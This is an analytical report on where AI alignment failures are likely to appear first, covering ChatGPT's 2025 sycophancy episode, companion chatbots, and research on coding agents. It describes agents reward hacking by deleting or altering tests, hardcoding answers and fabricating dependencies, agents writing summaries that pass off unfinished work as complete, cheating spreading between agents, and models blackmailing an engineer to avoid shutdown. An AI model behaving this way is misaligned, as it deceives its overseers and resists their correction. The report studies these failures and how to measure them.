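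The terms of payment could also change the result. In the racing model, a firm skips a long trial because proof adds too little to the price. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* explains that Medicare's add-on payment for new hospital technology, worth up to $1,040 per stroke patient for one AI product, requires a "substantial clinical benefit". The American Medical Association gives many new services temporary billing codes so that data can build up before they face a higher standard, according to its *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*. A larger market with conditions like these might produce more evidence, whereas the mammography payment mainly increased use.

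A new Medicare payment may allow a proper test. In 2026 Medicare set a national average payment of $1,012 in doctors' offices and imaging centres for AI that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, according to BriefGlance's *New Reimbursement Unlocks AI-Powered Heart Disease Diagnosis for Millions*, which reads like a company announcement. Researchers could compare this software with similar heart software whose payment did not change. If use of the plaque software rose from 2 to 10 per 1,000 scans while use of the other rose from 2 to 4, the new payments would account for about 6 of the extra 8. Several large private insurers began covering plaque analysis at around the same time, so the estimate would combine the effects of their coverage and Medicare's.

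Counting uses would be easy, but researchers would also have to record when each new competitor released its product and what evidence it had at the time, then check whether the companies that arrived after the payment had less evidence than those that came before. Even a clear answer would apply only to software that hospitals and doctors bill for, not to free chatbots.

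## Where are alignment failures likely to appear first at scale?

More than 2,000 court decisions mention material that AI invented, partly because lawyers look up their opponents' citations. Nobody checks a chatbot's answers to a pupil in the same way. The domains with the most known AI failures may therefore not have the most failures overall.

Suppose people use AI for some purpose *N* times a year, an alignment failure occurs in a share *p* of those uses, and people detect a share *d* of the failures. They then detect *Npd* failures a year and miss *Np*(1 − *d*). The table compares two uses, with invented figures and a failure rate of one in 1,000 for both.

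| Use | Uses a year (*N*) | Share detected (*d*) | All failures | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 million | 0.9 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Tutoring | 10 million | 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |

AI fails at the same rate in coding and tutoring, but people use it ten times as often for coding, so coding has ten times as many failures. Coding has 180 times as many failures that anybody sees, and tutoring has almost as many unseen failures as coding. Anyone who relied on reported failures would therefore conclude that AI was 18 times as likely to fail in coding.

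A large market raises *N*. It could lower or raise *p*, because a company with more revenue can afford more testing but also has more reason to train its models on commercial targets. Detection depends less on revenue than on whether somebody checks the result.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

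OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures and adjusting the models to produce higher-scoring answers. An update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.95. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.75. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.74. Training rewards flattery once approval counts for more than about 31%.

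The update had effectively passed a controlled trial on a process measure, because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction. It had no specific launch test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for the model discourage it. As with practice grades in the Turkish school experiment, the process measure looked good while the outcome it stood for got worse.

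Many users probably never recognised the flattery because they liked the answers, so people may have detected only a tiny share of cases. But ChatGPT had enough users for the problem to be noticed anyway. If one in 100,000 of its weekly users had complained publicly, there would have been 5,000 complaints. At the same rate, a tutoring app with 20,000 pupils could expect 0.2 complaints, and its maker might never learn that anything was wrong. When a product is very large, people can notice a pattern within days even if they miss nearly every instance of it.

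OpenAI then promised to test for flattery before launches, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user data look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's goals clearly differed from those OpenAI wanted, which fits the definition of an alignment failure used here. Fortune also reported a hacker's claim to have found changes in the chatbot's hidden instructions that could explain the flattery. If the instructions caused it, the model was partly following them. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions as a stopgap, so the two versions would probably have differed whatever caused the flattery.

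### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a character, often a friend or romantic partner, over weeks or months. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-year-old who formed a long relationship with a character on the Character.AI service and then died by suicide. According to the paper, the product had no way of directing him to help when he showed signs of self-harm, and it allowed a minor to have emotionally intimate conversations.

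A relationship with an AI can end in harm even if no single message is dangerous. Suppose a filter blocks any message with a risk score above 0.8, and a teenager exchanges 3,000 messages with the AI that all score between 0.2 and 0.4. The filter would block none of them. A program that looked at the whole conversation might notice the teenager withdrawing from everyone else, but companies would have to build and run one.

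It is unclear whether such cases are alignment failures. If a company designs a chatbot to make users emotionally attached and it does, the product is working as intended and the fault lies in the design. If the company only wanted people to enjoy the conversations, but training the model to increase time spent chatting taught it to keep a distressed teenager talking, that would be an alignment failure. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without knowing what the company trained the model to do, which families' lawsuits may eventually reveal.

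Counting the cases is hard too. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, had two matching entries for 2024, covering two people. It had 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

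Nine of the 12 entries were reports about individuals or safety tests. The other three described many people, and one of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. These three entries account for nearly the whole 2025 total. Recorded harm therefore rose more than 5,000-fold mostly because organisations had published information about large groups, so the increase is very weak evidence about whether chatbots became more dangerous.

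### Coding agents that pass the test without doing the work

Coding agents provide the clearest examples of reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually train these agents on real bugs that have already been fixed in public software projects. They restore the project to its state just before the fix and ask the agent to repair it. The agent earns a reward if its version passes hidden tests that the project failed before the original fix and passed after it.

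An agent can earn that reward honestly, but it can also delete or alter tests, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or make the program stop early and report success. It may also be able to look up the original fix, because developers usually copy a project's whole history before resetting the files.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to set up software without a component it needed. The agents wrote a replacement, and the tests passed only because of it. Telling them not to do this made it less common but did not stop it.

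Detecting 90% of failures may be realistic for ordinary bugs, which tend to show up when a program runs. It is probably too optimistic for reward hacks, because an agent is rewarded only for the hacks that pass the check. If an agent produces 1,000 bad repairs during training and the tests catch 900, training discourages whatever the agent did in those 900 cases and reinforces what it did in the other 100. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes the related point that tests can show whether a repair passes but not whether the agent reached it legitimately.

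Reviewing the agent's work doesn't fully solve this. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that AIs sometimes write summaries that convince reviewers that unfinished work is complete. This occasionally happened even when an AI reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating.

If people in the first example detect only half of the coding failures, they would see 50,000 and miss 50,000, more than five times as many as they miss in tutoring. Coding has more unseen failures than tutoring whenever people detect less than 90.5% of its failures, so it could easily lead in both seen and unseen failures.

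Researchers can measure part of the gap between apparent and real successes by using two checkers. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four small open models against a checker they could fool and reserving a stricter one for audits. If 60% of programs passed the first checker and 45% passed the second, at least a quarter of the apparent successes would be false.

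### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents may fail far more often in teams than when tested alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents.

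Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who did not read it.

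When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, which reduced the spread, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see its neighbours' code and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

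These results mean that *p* and *d* can depend on each other. If a weak check marks a cheat as a success, other agents may copy it, so poor detection can raise the failure rate. Companies that use large teams of agents with automatic checks would be the most exposed, and these companies are likely to be in valuable markets such as software.

The percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because an honest agent could never pass in these experiments, which made cheating unusually tempting, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results also varied greatly by model. Every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so one experiment isn't enough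 to rank the companies.

### What do incident databases show?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw incident counts mix up how widely people use a system, how often a use does harm and how likely someone is to report it. These three factors roughly match *N*, *p* and *d*. If reports triple in a year while use doubles and the chance of a report rises by half, each use is no more likely to do harm than before.

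Most public databases of AI incidents depend on journalists. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 articles from three such databases, each of which defines an incident differently. Mengesha and colleagues warn that these collections contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, predicts that public interest in AI will increase reporting and growing familiarity will reduce it. It says under-reporting is probably the much larger problem.

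Large consumer companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked 1,901 incidents to the companies involved. OpenAI had more incidents than any company that files reports with the SEC except Alphabet, followed by TikTok, Anthropic and X. That could mean that consumer products fail more often, but they also have hundreds of millions of users and daily press coverage, which a firm that supplies software to hospitals does not.

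The sectors keep such different records that their totals cannot show which has the most failures.

| Sector | Who might notice a failure | Main public record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Opponents and judges | Charlotin's database of court decisions | Private advice and contracts |
| Medicine | Doctors who check the output | Recalls and safety reports to the FDA | Products outside FDA review, and harm nobody traces to software |
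| Finance | The firm, when it loses money | Regulators' orders | Good borrowers whom a model refused |
| Education | Exam markers, often much later | News reports and academic studies | Slow losses of learning |
| Coding | Programmers, tests and companies' logs | Experiments and some company reports | Cheats that passed the tests in private code |

Even a company with complete logs can miss failures, and most users of AI keep no comparable logs. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

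The law does little to help outsiders learn about AI failures. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report certain serious incidents to authorities but does not require anyone to publish the reports. California's rules cover only a few leading developers and the most serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that outsiders cannot determine what caused a failure when a company keeps the detailed records to itself.

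### Which failures do commercial targets produce?

Commercial targets, such as approval, time spent or tasks completed, are process measures that also bring in money. A target can cause an alignment failure if the developer trains or selects models on it, if it sometimes rises when users are worse off, and if the checks fail to distinguish those increases from real improvements. All three conditions held when ChatGPT became flattering, and they also hold when an agent learns to pass tests without repairing the program.

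| Case | What the system was aiming at | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 | Users' approval, among other scores | Alignment failure |
| Coding agents that fool tests | Passing the tests | Alignment failure |
| The habit of inventing legal citations | Giving the kind of answer raters prefer | Probably an alignment failure |
| Companion chatbots | Possibly longer conversations, but outsiders do not know | Unclear |
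| The Epic sepsis model | Predicting sepsis | Ordinary error |
| False alarms from AI-writing detectors | Telling human text from AI text | Ordinary error |
| Homework chatbots that gave answers | What the student asked for | Neither, if the maker intended this |

Many of the worst cases in the four sectors were ordinary errors. Jiao and colleagues describe an American school where an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. The detector was set up to find the right thing but misidentified the bag, and nobody confirmed the alarm before the police responded. Among the 1,331 child-related incidents they collected, harm most often accompanied problems with deployment, oversight or misuse rather than defects in the model. This finding is provisional because their two coders agreed only moderately about causes.

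Some harm comes from conflicts between people. If the allegations against UnitedHealth were true, its program would have ended patients' care early to the company's benefit. That would be wrong, but the program would have been serving the company that chose it.

The first large numbers of alignment failures should appear in general assistants and coding agents, which have very large markets and are trained more directly on approval and apparent completion than older medical and financial models. Those older models are less likely to have alignment failures because they learn from recorded outcomes. Developers train a sepsis model on who developed sepsis, not on whether nurses approved of its alerts. The failures should then enter medicine, law and education through products built on the same models as the assistants and agents. A health chatbot that agrees with a worried user's own diagnosis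 would have the same failure as ChatGPT when it flatters users, but could do more harm.

### Do failures concentrate where developers test least?

The opposing prediction is that failures will be most common in small or unpaid uses, because developers test most where they earn the most. In Tsoy's model, a market 100 times larger has a tenth of the error rate if no new firms enter. Thousands of paying software customers can complain about a faulty coding agent and leave, while a teenager asking for free advice has much less influence on the developer.

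OpenAI's account of the flattery partly supports this. The company wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. But the failure occurred in its main product, which it tested extensively. Agents' cheating on software tests is also hard to reconcile with the opposing prediction, since software is one of the most valuable uses of AI. Testing lowers the failure rate only if the tests measure the right thing.

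Specialist and unpaid uses often run on the same models as profitable ones, so their safety depends heavily on whether alignment training carries over from one use to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates this at Anthropic. Nearly all of the safety training for the company's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. When researchers put the models in fictional situations where they acted as agents, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues mostly attribute this to the lack of safety training for agents.

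Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations very similar to the tests reduced average misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. But training on near copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it could hide a problem without fixing it.

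Training the model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas matched the best results from the test-like examples with about 1/28 as much data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In these experiments, teaching reasons carried over to new situations better than teaching correct actions.

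Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs before its final training scored about the same on realistic tests as an assistant and agent as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents each had been trained on beforehand. Anthropic does not treat the question as settled either. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's researchers study what happens inside models partly because they need to anticipate how training will shape the models' alignment.

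The experimental results are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues mainly tested a few kinds of misbehaviour on older models. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it. Their encouraging results are therefore weakest as evidence about the failures that commercial targets are most likely to produce.

The next table returns to the coding and tutoring example, under the assumption that alignment training cuts the failure rate in coding by 90%. The share of that improvement that reaches tutoring varies.

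| Improvement that carries over | Coding failures seen | Coding failures unseen | Tutoring failures seen | Tutoring failures unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| A fifth | 9,000 | 1,000 | 410 | 7,790 |
| All | 9,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

If little carries over, tutoring has several times as many unseen failures as coding, as the opposing prediction suggests. But coding has at least 18 times as many visible failures in every row, so news reports would give the same impression whichever prediction was right.

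### What would count against each prediction?

An audit could compare the failure rates directly by closely reviewing random samples of 20,000 coding sessions and 20,000 tutoring sessions. If the rate in coding is one in 1,000, reviewers should find about 20 failures in the coding sample. People in the example use tutoring a tenth as often, so tutoring would have more failures overall only if reviewers found more than 200 in its sample.

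More than 200 failures in the tutoring sample would count against the prediction that alignment failures first become numerous in the largest markets. Twenty or fewer would count against the opposing prediction, since the less tested use would be no more prone to failure. A number in between would mean that tutoring was riskier per use but coding still had more failures in total. The reviewers would also have to estimate how many failures they miss, for example by planting 200 known failures in each sample. If they found 150 of those in coding and 50 in tutoring, they should multiply their counts of other failures by 1.33 and 4, respectively.

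Researchers could also compare a model's behavior before and after its developer starts testing for a problem. In 2025, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery. Researchers could measure flattery before and after those tests were added, both in ChatGPT and in tutoring or health products built on the same models. If flattery fell equally everywhere, the training would be carrying over and small uses would not be especially exposed. If it fell only in the situations OpenAI tested, that would support the prediction that small uses are more exposed.

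The two predictions also differ about what happens when a use becomes more profitable. If commercial targets are the main cause of failures, reward hacking should become more common as companies train harder on that use, at least until they improve the checks. If companies test more profitable uses more thoroughly and the testing works, reward hacking should become less common. Vaid's results show that some recent models still cheat readily, but establishing a trend would require running the same test on successive models, including problems that an honest agent can solve.

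The claim that failures go unseen in tutoring and personal advice could also be wrong. If schools compared AI tutors' conversations with pupils' supervised exam results and found few cases of empty praise or copied answers, the unseen total would be much smaller than the example suggests. If teachers caught most of the planted failures, a 5% detection rate would be far too low an estimate.

A fall in reported coding failures could mean that agents are cheating less or that people are catching less of it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading what a model writes. Researchers would need to repeat the planted-failure test each year to know which explanation was right.
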